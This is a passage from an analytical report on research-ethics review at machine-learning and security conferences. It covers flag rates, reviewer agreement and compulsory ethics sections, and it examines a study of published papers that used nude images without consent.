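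ICLR gave priority for ethics review to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, and reviewed weaker papers only if the chairs were thinking of accepting them. This keeps problems out of the proceedings efficiently, but researchers who submit weak papers get no advice and may send the same work elsewhere. At NeurIPS in 2021, Bengio and colleagues instead assigned ethics reviewers to flagged papers regardless of their chances of acceptance, because they wanted every author to learn from the process.

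ICLR also tried conditional acceptance for five papers that were technically sound but unclear on some ethical point. The authors had to address the committee's concerns before the chairs would accept the papers. The chairs either accepted the other flagged papers after the authors clarified matters or rejected them for technical reasons, so ICLR apparently rejected none on ethical grounds alone.

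Conditional acceptance was new to ICLR, but NeurIPS had used it in 2020 and 2021. It is useful because authors make their changes while the chairs can still refuse the paper. For the detector team, the conditions could be that the final version contains no photographs and that the dataset stays offline, both of which a chair could check in a few minutes.

### Flags and outcomes since 2020

NeurIPS has published more figures than the other machine-learning conferences described here, though it reports different things each year.

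| Year | Submissions | Flagged papers | Flag rate | Ethics reviewers | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 received ethics reviews | Not reported | Not reported | 4 rejected, 7 conditionally accepted |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 105 | 1 rejected, 8 conditionally accepted |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.37% | 128 | 4 severe cases in the datasets track |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.77% | 396 | Not reported |
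| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.48% | 377 | Not reported |
| 2025 | 21,575 | Not reported | Not reported | 641 | Not reported |

The submission totals for 2022 to 2024 include the datasets track, while those for 2021 and 2025 cover only the main track. The counts for 2022 and 2023 come from NeurIPS (2023), and those for 2024 come from a fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2024). The 2025 fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025) gives the number of ethics reviewers but not the number of flags, and *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) does not mention flags either.

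In 2020, papers went to ethics reviewers only if they had both strong technical reviews and a flag, which explains why so few did. The blog Computational Complexity (2021) quotes the chairs as saying they rejected four papers "because of ethical considerations". The seven conditionally accepted papers needed changes such as a fuller discussion of risks or the removal of a problematic dataset.

In 2021, the chairs rejected one main-track paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. They eventually accepted all eight conditionally accepted papers. The datasets track joined the process late that year. Reviewers flagged ten of its papers, and the organisers rejected one partly for ethical reasons.

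In 2021, the chairs accepted 16% of papers flagged for ethical concerns, against 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, against 20% overall. Bengio and colleagues found that some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them, for example because the results were badly presented, so these differences should not be attributed to the ethics process.

The fullest account of outcomes for 2022 covers the NeurIPS datasets track. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report that 31 flagged papers in that track had a confirmed ethical issue. They rated the issue as minor in two papers, serious in 25 and severe in four. The ethics chairs recommended either rejection or conditional acceptance for the four severe cases and left the decision to the track's chairs. Luccioni and colleagues don't say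 how many the track rejected.

Conferences on language technology show a similar pattern. The North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics sent 143 of the 1,797 main-track papers at its 2021 conference, or 8%, to its ethics committee (NAACL, 2021). The chairs conditionally accepted six papers, which they later confirmed, and rejected one, according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021). The main conference of the parent association, ACL, had 391 flagged papers in 2024, and its ethics chairs thought 75 of them needed a full review. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) list 27 papers with major issues, 24 with minor ones, one with none, and four that the committee recommended rejecting.

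Few rejections might mean that reviewers find little wrong, or that chairs prefer to have authors fix their papers. The 2022 results support the second explanation, at least for datasets, because 25 of the 31 confirmed issues were serious but the ethics chairs did not recommend rejection over them.

### Empty flags and false alarms

A reviewer can flag a paper with one click, but if the flag doesn't specify the problem, an ethics reviewer has to spend several hours working out what it was. Luccioni and colleagues found that 115 of the 419 flags in the main track in 2022, or 27%, didn't specify an issue. Somebody had to go through all 115 papers by hand, and 103 of them, about 90%, had no apparent ethical problem.

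Those 103 papers account for a quarter of main-track flags. The true share of false alarms was probably higher, because some of the 304 flags with a named issue must have been mistaken too. In the datasets track, every flag had a named issue, yet 50 of the 81 flagged papers turned out to have no issue.

Of the 115 papers with empty flags, 12 did not get a clean result, so chairs who ignored all such flags could have missed up to 12 papers with a real problem. Asking reviewers for a reason is better than ignoring empty flags. The 2022 form let reviewers choose a category but gave them no space for comments, and both ordinary and ethics reviewers complained that they did not understand what the flag was for.

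In 2023 NeurIPS required main-track reviewers who flagged a paper to name at least one area of concern, but they could tick "privacy and security" without explaining whose privacy they meant. ICML's 2026 form does not require reviewers to name an area.

Some false alarms came from the review form. In 2021 NeurIPS listed plagiarism among the ethical issues that reviewers could tick, although the program chairs were supposed to handle it. Reviewers flagged 47 papers for research integrity, compared with 51 for privacy and security, which covers consent.

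### Problems that nobody flagged

In both 2021 and 2022, organisers searched the submissions by keyword and found papers with clear ethical problems that no reviewer had flagged. The 2022 search terms included surveillance, facial recognition and the generation of biometric data. Neither year's organisers say how many papers they found this way.

A keyword search finds only the problems that someone anticipated. None of the published example search terms concerns nudity or intimate images, and most lists would miss a paper that describes its data as "images collected from the web" anyway.

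The number of flags is not enough to estimate what share of problems reviewers miss, because that share also depends on how many unflagged papers have problems. The 2022 datasets track had 447 submissions, 81 flags and 31 confirmed issues. Reviewers missed 24% of the problems (10 of 41) if ten of the 366 unflagged papers had one, but 76% (100 of 131) if 100 of them did. The only way to find out is to check papers that nobody flagged, for example a random sample.

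In 2021, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees to see how consistent its decisions were. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) puts the overlap at a little over 13% and attributes the disagreement to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag. If both committees had flagged papers at random, they would have had about half a paper in common on average. Reviewers therefore did better than chance, but whether a paper received an ethics review still depended mostly on who read it.

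A method that ecologists use to count animals can turn these numbers into a rough estimate of how many papers with problems the reviewers missed. The estimate assumes that every flag was correct and that the committees worked independently. The second committee flagged 3 of the 23 papers that the first had flagged, so it seems to catch about 13% of problems. If its 22 flags are 13% of the total, about 169 papers had problems (23 × 22 ÷ 3). The two committees together flagged 42 of these and missed about 127.

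That estimate is unreliable because many flags are false alarms. If only ten of each committee's flags were correct, including the three they shared, the same calculation gives 33 papers with problems (10 × 10 ÷ 3), and each committee caught about 30% of them. The method also underestimates the total if some problems are obvious to both committees and others are easy to miss. Neither estimate is reliable enough to quote as the rate at which NeurIPS misses problems, though in both estimates each committee missed most of them.

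Reviewers on the same committee rarely flag the same paper. In 2021, only 8 of the 9,122 submissions had a flag from more than one reviewer. A paper will probably go through without a flag if the one reviewer who would have noticed its photographs isn't assigned to it.

*The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) looked at NeurIPS papers that used crowdsourcing, meaning they paid people online to do small tasks such as labelling. Of 48 such papers in 2021, nine disclosed a review by an IRB and eight mentioned consent. Yet reviewers flagged only 30 of all the papers submitted that year under the research-practice category, which includes IRB review.

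Many of the 39 papers that did not mention a board may not have needed one, since paying someone to label pictures often isn't research on that person. Authors may also have obtained consent without reporting it. Still, the comparison suggests that reviewers seldom flag a paper for what it omits. This matters for papers that use scraped photographs, where the usual sign of a problem is a missing discussion of consent.

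The same study gives some evidence that asking directly increases disclosure. When the NeurIPS checklist began to ask about pay and IRB review in 2021, the share of crowdsourcing papers that disclosed pay rose from 12% to 54%, but the share that disclosed IRB review hardly changed, from 18% to 19%. Authors may find it easier to report pay than to explain why they didn't seek IRB review.

### Whether fewer flags mean better conduct

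The flag rate at NeurIPS fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023. The organisers were "heartened", especially by the datasets track, and believed researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The rate would also fall if reviewers looked less carefully or the form discouraged flagging.

In the main track, the rate fell from 3.48% to 3.20%, but the change in the form could explain the whole decline, so it isn't evidence of better conduct. Reviewers had to name an area in 2023, whereas 80 of the 362 main-track flags that NeurIPS counted for 2022 named none. Without those 80, the 2022 rate was 2.7%, so flags that named an area became more common. Even this comparison is uncertain, because some reviewers who would have left the area blank in 2022 may have ticked one in 2023 only because they had to.

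The organisers have a better case in the datasets track, where the flagging rate fell from 25% to 11% while submissions more than doubled. If reviewers had flagged papers in both tracks at the 2022 rates, they would have flagged about 674 in 2023. They flagged 172 fewer, and about four-fifths of that difference came from the datasets track.

Authors in that track may well have improved. Ethics reviewers in 2022 often recommended better documentation of consent and privacy, and NeurIPS published its Code of Ethics in 2023. But most of the track's flags in 2022 were false alarms, so the flag rate could have halved simply because reviewers raised fewer false alarms. Comparing the number of confirmed problems in 2023 with the 31 from 2022 would help settle this, but the organisers did not give a 2023 count.

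The 2022 totals are uncertain. Luccioni and colleagues counted 419 flags in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, while the next year's organisers reported 362 and 112 for the same conference. The two groups may have counted at different stages of the review. Because their counts differ so much, a year-to-year change of a fraction of a percentage point means very little.

In 2024 the rate rose to 5.48%. The organisers' reasoning would imply that conduct became much worse in a single year, though nobody seems to have suggested this. The datasets track had grown again, but that does not explain the rise, because reviewers flagged 958 papers and would have flagged about 700 at the 2023 rates for each track. Reviewers may have become more alert, or new kinds of research may have raised more concerns.

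There is no direct evidence that reviewers now look less carefully, but there are reasons to worry. The 2025 program chairs wrote that rapid growth made it more likely that less experienced people would handle papers. They also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an argument with the authors. Tired reviewers may skip an optional ethics question, while inexperienced ones could flag too much because they are unsure what counts. The flag rate depends on the behaviour of both authors and reviewers, and no published figure separates the two.

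### How often ethics reviewers agree

Ethics reviewers have more relevant expertise than ordinary reviewers, which might make them more likely to agree about a flagged paper. NeurIPS has not tested this with a two-committee experiment, but in 2021 it obtained two ethics reviews for each of 202 papers, and Bengio and colleagues reported how the pairs compared.

In 61% of these papers, at least one ethics reviewer found no ethical issue, and in 42% of those cases the other reviewer did find one. Both therefore found an issue in about 39% of the papers, neither did in about 35%, and they disagreed on about 26%. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, whereas two reviewers who flagged issues just as often but at random would have agreed about half the time.

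Ethics reviewers found it harder to agree on whether the authors had dealt with the issue. On about 35% of the papers, one ethics reviewer thought the authors had failed to acknowledge it and the other thought they had acknowledged it adequately. The NeurIPS consent clause requires the same kind of judgement, so two ethics reviewers could easily disagree about whether to accept the detector team's explanation.

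Some disagreement is healthy, and these pairs looked only at papers already flagged, which probably include many borderline cases. But disagreement makes the outcome less predictable for authors and gives a chair who wants to accept the paper a respectable reason to do so.

In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) compared ethics reviewers with the ordinary reviewers who had flagged the papers. They read all 96 publicly available ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers, and judged 86 (89.6%) consistent with the original flag.

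That figure shows that ethics reviewers usually read the flag and respond to it, but not that they agree with it. Liu and colleagues counted an ethics review as consistent if it mentioned at least one of the issues the ordinary reviewer had raised, or if the ordinary reviewer had given no reason for the flag. An ethics reviewer who wrote that a privacy concern was unfounded could therefore have counted as consistent.

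The sample also over-represents accepted papers, because it includes every accepted paper that had an ethics review but only those rejected papers whose authors chose to publish their reviews. The ethics reviews of another 215 rejected papers remain private, and those papers may include some of the worst cases.

### What ethics reviewers ask for

In 64 of the 96 reviews, reviewers recommended adding something to the paper, such as a discussion of misuse or details of how the authors had protected participants. In six, they recommended removing something. Reviewers asked authors to identify or discuss an ethical issue in 49 reviews and to reduce the harm in 26, though in some of those 26 a fuller discussion was enough.

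Adding a paragraph is a reasonable remedy for a general method that someone might misuse, but it does little for a person whose photograph is in the dataset. The detector paper needs removals, which ethics reviewers rarely recommended. One reviewer recommended dropping another paper's experiments on predicting whether people are attractive, or replacing them with something less fraught.

Ethics reviewers were sometimes lenient when a problem was common in the field. One argued against rejecting a paper for using two questionable image collections, JFT-300M and JFT-3B, because they were "reasonably established datasets" and one set of authors should not have to answer for them. USENIX Security rejects this argument when authors make it. If every ethics reviewer accepted it, no team would ever have to answer for using a popular dataset of nude images, though it does seem unfair to punish one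 team for a common practice.

Reviewers also depend on what authors choose to disclose. Liu and colleagues found that only 768 of the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2021, about a third, discussed their effects on society. In a random sample of 231 of these discussions, the authors proposed a way to reduce a harm in 26 and had put one into practice in five. NeurIPS had asked about negative effects, but 84 of the discussions covered positive ones, usually alongside the negative. The authors often placed responsibility on malicious users, the people who would apply the method, or future research.

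### What authors do with the advice

Of the ethics reviews that Liu and colleagues read, 56 received replies from authors, who always accepted at least some of the suggestions. The response rate was lower across the whole conference. Bengio and colleagues counted replies to 140 of 452 ethics reviews (31%), though authors who expect rejection have less reason to reply.

Authors who promise changes during review may not make them. Liu and colleagues point out that in 2021 NeurIPS verified promised changes before acceptance only for the eight papers it had accepted conditionally. For the others, the chairs relied on the authors to do what they had said.

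It is harder to tell whether the advice changes the research itself. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) points out that earlier studies looked at single review cycles or at ethical practice in general, and did not examine whether ethics reviews shape research. The friendly replies from 2021 cannot settle the question, because most authors in that sample were about to have a paper accepted.

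The chairs of NAACL 2021 concluded that ethics review was "highly valuable" but very difficult to do well in its current form. They thought that a conference's program committee was not the best group to ensure that research meets ethical standards, and that as much of the review as possible should happen before authors submit. Review of photographs of people would be most useful before anyone downloads them. A reviewer who flags the detector paper in June can still keep the pictures out of print, but the team has already had them on its server for months.

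## What happened when security conferences enforced ethics rules

In 2025 USENIX Security rejected 350 papers without review for breaking its submission policies. Many lacked the ethics section that the conference had just made compulsory. The chairs rejected these papers for breaking formal rules, so the rejections are weak evidence that anyone judged the ethics of the research. They therefore don't show that USENIX Security is stricter about ethics than machine-learning conferences, which rarely reject a paper after ethics review.

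Reviewers make that judgement, along with a research ethics committee (REC) at three of the four leading security conferences. USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) have such a committee, but CCS does not.

### How a research ethics committee works

In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a paper for CCS 2026, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied how the four conferences handle ethics. They read 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms, and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers. Some of the senior researchers had chaired an REC and described the usual procedure.

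An ordinary reviewer flags a paper on the review form. One or two committee members then read it and send the authors questions through the conference's submission site. After the authors answer, the committee makes a recommendation. It cannot reject a paper, and the program chairs make the final decision.

USENIX Security and IEEE S&P were the first of the four to set up committees, in 2022. The USENIX chairs' message for that year's conference (USENIX, 2022) describes a committee of 15 reviewers. Two of them examined each flagged paper, along with its reviews and the reviewers' discussion. If there was an ethical problem, the whole committee advised on how to reduce it, and the authors could correct factual errors.

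By 2024 the committee also took part in the reviewers' online discussion. According to the chairs' message from USENIX (2024), its concerns could be added to the criteria for a revision. A shepherd helped authors meet those criteria before the conference accepted the paper. If the nudity detector team had submitted there, the chairs could have required them to remove the six printed photographs, and the shepherd could have checked that they did. At NeurIPS in 2021, by contrast, the chairs checked promised changes for only eight papers.

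The committee shrank from 15 members in 2022 to ten, including its leader, in 2024, while the number of reviewed submissions rose from 1,414 to 2,176. Neither message includes the number of papers that the committee examined or that the chairs rejected on its advice, so readers cannot calculate a flag rate from them as they can for NeurIPS.

The committee members' expertise in 2022 included human-subjects research, internet measurement, reverse engineering and vulnerability disclosure (telling a product's maker about a security flaw so that it can fix it). This suits the usual problems in security research, but it is less clear who would have recognised the problems with a scraped image dataset. Two researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed said that USENIX Security added philosophers to the committee in 2025 and paired them with technical members.

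At CCS, the track chairs for each research area handle ethical concerns about its papers. They know the methods well, which helps them judge whether an experiment could have crashed someone's server. But they may have no particular knowledge of consent or privacy, and two tracks could treat the same kind of dataset differently without anyone noticing.

### The paper that prompted the committees

The interviewees most often connected the new procedures with a paper known as "Hypocrite Commits". Its authors had sent deliberately flawed code to the developers of Linux, an open-source operating system, to see whether the developers would catch the flaws. They did not ask the developers for consent. IEEE S&P accepted the paper for its 2021 conference, and the authors withdrew it after a public outcry.

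Peer review had partly caught the problem. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the researchers were advised during review to contact their IRB, which decided that the study was not human-subjects research. Reviewers who treated that decision as final had no reason to object further. The same could easily happen with scraped photographs, which boards often exempt because they are public, but an REC gives reviewers someone else to ask.

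But the research is over by the time a committee sees a paper. The researchers in the Hantke study generally wanted rejection to be a last resort, and thought it should depend on whether the authors could still repair the harm. A team that forgot to report a security flaw can still report it during the review, but a team that mistreated its participants can't undo that. Collecting nude photographs without consent is mostly harm that can't be undone, although the team can still delete the files and cancel the release.

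Conferences have sometimes compromised by publishing a controversial paper with a statement about its ethics on the first page. One example is Encore, a 2015 study of web censorship that raised fears for users in countries with repressive governments. Some interviewees liked the openness of this approach. Others thought it set a bad precedent, and one pointed out that copies on preprint servers usually lack the statement. Such a statement would be a poor solution for a paper that prints nude photographs, because the photographs would still be published.

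### What the 2025 rejections count

Hantke and colleagues write that the compulsory ethics section surprised many authors and led to a rejection rate of over 20% in the first of the conference's two submission cycles, "primarily due to missing ethics sections". This figure appears to be the share of submissions that the chairs rejected on formal grounds before any review, not the share that reviewers found unethical. It can't be the overall rejection rate, because the conference accepted fewer than one paper in five in 2024.

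The program chairs of the 2025 conference administratively rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7%) "for not being compliant with the submission policies", 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. Doupé (2025), who has helped to run several of these conferences, quotes these figures from the chairs' own message in the talk *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*.

This count covers every kind of breach, and the quoted sentence does not give the number of papers that lacked an ethics section. Hantke and colleagues cite the same message when they say that missing sections were the main reason in the first cycle.

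The two accounts are consistent. If 245 papers were more than 20% of the first cycle's submissions, that cycle had fewer than 1,225 submissions. The second cycle then had more than 1,160, of which the chairs refused at most about 9%.

In 2024, the chairs desk rejected 100 papers for breaking submission policies, or 4.4% of the total (the other 2,176 submissions were valid). At that rate, they would have desk rejected about 105 papers in 2025 instead of 350. The new ethics requirement probably explains much of the difference, but not necessarily all of it, because the conference also introduced its open-science policy in 2025 and required authors to discuss their compliance with it.

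Changes to the instructions may also help explain why rejections fell by more than half in the second cycle. USENIX describes the discussion of ethics as mandatory in its call for papers. Its submission instructions list separate sections for ethics and open science among the changes from earlier editions, "including from cycle 1", so the rule seems to have become clearer or stricter after the first cycle. Authors in the second cycle had presumably also heard about the rejections in the first.

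The episode shows that a large conference can enforce an ethics rule if the rule is easy to check. Looking for a section heading takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of ethics. Enforcement also seems to have worked quickly, since most authors complied in the second cycle.

It doesn't show that anyone read the sections critically. The detector team could have passed the formal check by writing "We used only publicly available images" under the right heading. Another team could have lost its place at the conference for lacking a separate ethics section, even if its methods section explained how it got consent from everyone in its pictures.

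For 2026, USENIX also lets chairs refuse a paper because its ethics statement is inadequate. Somebody has to read a statement to find it inadequate, so the number of papers refused for that reason would be better evidence of ethical review than the 350 refusals in 2025.

### What authors wrote when ethics sections were optional

Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers that the four conferences published in 2024, the year before the USENIX requirement. They checked each paper by hand for any discussion of ethics and for specific topics such as consent.

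| What the paper contains | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion of ethics | 839 | 73% |
| Some discussion of ethics | 315 | 27% |
| A separate ethics section | 270 | 23% |
| Disclosure of vulnerabilities | 257 | 22% |
| Weighing or reducing risks against benefits | 159 | 14% |
| Confidentiality | 110 | 10% |
| Informed consent | 89 | 8% |
| Compliance with the law | 56 | 5% |
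| Protection of vulnerable people | 11 | 1% |

Most of the 839 papers without any discussion of ethics presented theory, proofs, system designs or ways of finding flaws. They did not report on specific vulnerabilities or study people, so omitting the discussion was not always a failure.

Authors discussed ethics much more often when they had studied people directly. Of the 116 papers with human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, and all but 17 mentioned approval by a review board. Of the other 1,038 papers, only 213, about one in five, discussed ethics. A paper on scraped photographs could easily belong to this second group, since its authors never meet the people in the pictures.

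Sri Ramulu and colleagues' counts only partly support their abstract, which describes a strong focus on board approval and "a lack of discussion of balancing harms and benefits". About 150 papers mentioned a board's approval, including 52 that did not study human subjects, while 159 weighed or reduced risks. By these counts, the two practices were about equally common, and most papers did neither.

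The count of 159 is generous, however, because it includes papers that simply assert that the research harms nobody, without weighing possible harms. The contrast between reporting approval and weighing harm is clearer in the papers with human subjects, where 99 mentioned board approval but only 52 mentioned minimising harm to participants. It seems that authors reliably reported approval when they had it, but rarely weighed harms carefully.

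Some of the discussions would not have helped a reviewer much. A few papers said that the authors had followed ethical guidelines but did not name any. One defended its dataset as public and free of harmful material, such as depictions of abuse. Those points are relevant, but they don't show whether the people in the data had agreed to be included.

Published papers may also understate how much authors think about ethics. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 security researchers, and several described dropping ideas because they could find no ethical way to carry them out. Such decisions don't appear in published papers. People who agree to an interview about ethics are probably more careful than average, though, so these accounts may not be typical.

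Hantke and colleagues used a cruder method to cover a longer period, counting the papers from 2000 to 2024 that contained at least one term such as "ethical considerations" or "IRB approval". These terms hardly appeared for most of the 2000s, but by 2024 they appeared in 22.3% of papers, ranging from 16.5% at CCS to 28.3% at USENIX Security. The overall figure is close to the 27% that Sri Ramulu and colleagues found by hand for the same year.

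The growth shows that discussing ethics has become normal in security papers, but research has not necessarily become more ethical, because a paper counts even if it only mentions board approval once. Hantke and colleagues also warn that the rise may partly reflect a growing number of papers in fields that have always discussed ethics, such as the study of how people use security software. CCS may publish fewer papers of that kind, so its low figure does not prove that a conference needs an REC.

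### What reviewers and committees miss

An REC normally examines only the papers that reviewers flag. Several researchers in the Hantke study worried that reviewers who focus on the technical work miss ethical problems, so the committee never learns of them. Nobody in the study could say how often this happens.

Heavy workloads make reviewers more likely to overlook ethics problems. NDSS reports that its submissions rose from 694 in 2024 to 1,311 in 2025, and that 167 committee members wrote 3,629 reviews, an average of more than 20 each. A reviewer with that many papers may check whether a detector works without asking where its training pictures came from.

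Reviewers who do ask about ethics still depend on what the authors tell them. "I don't think you can determine if the research was done ethically", one researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues, adding that reviewers can only tell whether the authors addressed the issues in writing. Another had seen authors give their review board as little information as possible to get an easy approval. Authors could then truthfully report an approval that was based on very little information.

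Reviewers also bring different standards. One interviewee wanted to reject a paper immediately over its ethics, but the other reviewers disagreed. A reviewer criticised another interviewee's study after wrongly assuming that the students in it shared rooms, as American students often do. One good reason to have an REC is that it can correct such mistakes by asking the authors.

Differences between conferences are harder to correct. One participant in the Hantke study reported seeing a paper that one of the four conferences rejected on ethical grounds and another accepted. This is one person's recollection, and the paper and conferences are not named. The authors may have fixed the problem before resubmitting, or the second conference may have had good reasons to disagree. Still, the account is plausible, because each conference has its own rules and its own people to apply them, and authors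 routinely submit rejected papers elsewhere. If such cases are common, rejection mostly delays the publication of unethical work.

Earlier advice would avoid some of these problems, and three of the junior researchers said they wanted it. Two senior researchers said that a service where authors could ask about the ethics of a paper had closed because few people used it. One explanation they gave was that the authors who most need advice may not realise they have an ethical question.

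### Whether every paper should have an ethics section

That explanation is also the best argument for making the section compulsory. If authors write about ethics only when they see a problem, those who don't see one will write nothing. One researcher interviewed by Hantke and colleagues said that such authors write the papers with the most ethical problems. Davis and colleagues likewise suggest that ethical discussion in security papers often falls short because authors are unaware of what their work could do. If the section is compulsory, even a team that sees no problem with scraped photographs has to write something, and a reviewer can then ask why it doesn't mention the people in the photographs.

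More than half of the researchers in the Hantke study also said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their work. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference, and now uses that analysis as a starting point for new papers. The section does not count towards the page limit, so authors do not have to cut results to make room for it.

Opponents reply that people forced to write about ethics will write anything to satisfy the rule. Two junior researchers admitted they had copied text from other papers or used a language model to write the section. A senior researcher compared the rule to strict password policies, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. Some researchers whom Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed shared this worry, and one thought ethics sections lose their value if they become boilerplate.

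The requirement is also unpopular. One program chair said "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the desk rejections. Six interviewees thought some papers, such as those on cryptography or on analysing code on the researchers' own machines, do not need a detailed ethics discussion. Two doubted the effort was worthwhile when so few submissions had raised serious concerns. Half the interviewees complained that conferences change their guidelines from year to year, so authors have to relearn them.

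Copied text in an ethics section does little harm when the paper has no real ethical problem. If two teams both prove theorems and neither has dealt with people or live systems, the same two sentences may be accurate for both. But reviewers may read so many of these sections that they stop paying attention. A stock paragraph should make a reviewer suspicious when the paper uses photographs of people, because it cannot explain where those pictures came from. Text from a language model is harder to spot, since a model can write a fluent page about stakeholders for almost any project. A reviewer would have to check it against the methods section.

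Neither study can show whether the compulsory ethics section improves research. Sri Ramulu and colleagues studied papers that predate the requirement. Hantke and colleagues left 2025 out of their keyword count because USENIX Security papers had to discuss ethics that year, whether or not their authors took it seriously. They held their interviews after the requirement took effect, but recruited the junior researchers from authors whose papers the conferences had published in 2025. People who had a paper rejected for a missing section, and might have had the strongest objections, were therefore less likely to take part.

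The case for a compulsory ethics section is strong for research on images of people, where authors often fail to see a problem and writing a page of explanation takes little effort. It is much weaker for a mathematical proof. A conference that never enforced the rule would probably receive few ethics sections from the authors who most need to write one, though refusing a paper over a missing heading seems harsh in the rule's first year.

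## What published papers that use nude images show

Cintaqia and colleagues examined 153 published computing papers that used real nude images. None discussed whether the people in the images had consented, and more than half printed nude images as examples. Papers much like the invented one on nudity detection therefore do get published. These findings are weaker evidence about reviewers, because a published paper doesn't show whether a reviewer objected and the chairs overruled them.

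### How the team chose the papers

Arya and colleagues presented initial results from the project at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. The group published a two-page version in October 2025 at a conference on AI, ethics and society. That December, Cintaqia and colleagues presented the NeurIPS version in the position paper track.

In their 2024 talk, McDonald and colleagues listed their search terms and the number of papers each one found:

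| Search term | Papers found |
|---|---|
| "NudeNet" | 76 |
| "safety filtering" with "machine learning" | 135 |
| "adult image detection" | 296 |
| "pornographic image detection" | 307 |
| "nudity detection" | 335 |
| "pornographic images" with "machine learning" | 899 |
| Total | 2,048 |

The total is the sum of the rows, so a paper that matched two terms counts twice. The slides also give a figure of 364 papers without explaining it. This may be what remained after the team removed duplicates and irrelevant results. The team could have changed its search terms before finishing the review.

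The team kept a paper only if a computing venue had published it and its dataset contained real rather than generated nude images. Team members then reviewed the 153 papers by hand, using a set of questions. These covered facts, such as how many nude images the authors had collected, as well as how the authors presented their work and what they did with the images.

The researchers already saw ethical problems in this work in 2024, which could have influenced judgements such as whether a paper's justification was weak. That view is much less likely to have affected the main counts, because checking whether a figure contains a nude photograph takes little judgement.

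The searches probably missed some papers. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection counted over 250 academic works that cited NudeNet or used it, as 404 Media reported in *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*. The team's search for that name found 76. Many of the 250 may only cite the dataset or use software built from it, which would not meet the team's criteria. The search terms would also miss papers on other subjects that use scraped datasets containing nude pictures. The figure of 153 is therefore best treated as a minimum, and the percentages as a description of research on detecting nudity and pornography.

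Within that field, the percentages are more informative than a collection of scandals would be, because the team chose papers regardless of how carefully they handled their images.

### What the authors did with the images

Almost two-thirds of the papers, or about 100, created a new dataset. About 20 of these papers did not mention where the images came from. Others collected them from search engines, social networks or forums, including sites where people often post intimate images of others without consent.

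Some teams deliberately collected abusive material from online communities devoted to sexual violence, which the host has since banned. One paper used images it described as coming from hidden cameras. In a few papers, the collection criteria combined sexual keywords with words for young people and were so loose that the images collected could have included minors.

In the worked case, the detector team could say that it did not know which of its 10,000 photographs had been leaked. The hidden-camera paper leaves no such doubt, because it describes its images as hidden-camera footage, which indicates that the people shown were unaware of the camera. Under the present NeurIPS code, a reviewer would have a strong argument that such a paper builds on illegal activity.

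About a quarter of the papers reported that images had to be labelled by hand. In some cases annotators had to mark the position of people's genitals, and in others they had to identify sexual acts. Cintaqia and colleagues found the papers unclear about who did this work, and none described any safeguards to stop annotators sharing the images. Manual labelling may have been more common than reported. A detector needs labelled images, so the other teams must have reused existing labels, taken them from the source (for example, by treating everything from a pornographic site as nude), or labelled images by hand without reporting it.

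Most of the papers also did not describe any protection against leaks or any plan to delete the images.

More than half of the papers (at least 77) printed nude images as examples. They included papers at leading venues, and some left people's faces visible. The two-page version doesn't give the number with visible faces, but its ethics statement refers to a "large quantity" of papers with uncensored nude images, including known abuse images.

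Only five papers made their new datasets public, about one in twenty of those that created one. Papers commonly printed example images, the step with the least scientific value, but rarely released the dataset, the worst step in the worked case. Cintaqia and colleagues don't explain why so few teams released their images. Some may have wanted to protect the people shown, and others may have worried about copyright or not bothered. Even five releases can do a lot of damage, because anyone who downloads a dataset can share it again. NudeNet, for example, was available for years.

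The finding on consent is the most striking. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that 8% of the 2024 security papers they examined mentioned informed consent, although most of those papers did not study people. At that rate, about 12 of the 153 papers would have mentioned it. The comparison is a little unfair, since security researchers who recruit participants usually have a consent form to report, and someone who scrapes images does not. But all 153 papers used pictures of naked people, and a sentence saying that nobody had asked them for consent would have counted as discussing it.

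*Responsible AI & Unlearning*, a set of notes from the NeurIPS panel where the first author, Princessa Cintaqia, presented the work, gives a much larger figure of over eight million nude images used in the papers without consent. The figure needs confirmation because the notes misspell her surname and garble the names of several venues. It could also count the same images many times, since NudeNet contains more than 700,000 images and 11 papers that each used all of them would account for nearly eight million.

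### What the findings say about reviewers

The review cannot show what share of such papers reviewers stop, because it includes only published ones. It would include the same 153 papers whether reviewers had stopped 847 of 1,000 submissions or seven of 160. One venue may also have rejected some of the 153 on ethical grounds before another accepted them.

The printed images are the best evidence about reviewers, because anyone who opened the paper could see them. If each of the 77 papers had three reviewers, about 230 reviews came from people who could see a nude photograph in the paper. Some reviewers may have objected without success or persuaded the authors to blur a face, and some authors may have added the figure after acceptance. This seems unlikely for most of the papers, so many reviewers probably saw the images and accepted them.

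Those reviewers may have had no rule to enforce, however. NeurIPS and CVPR still have no rule on nude photographs in figures, and many smaller venues may have no ethics rules at all. The printed images show that reviewers tolerated the practice, but they are evidence of poor enforcement only at venues whose rules covered it.

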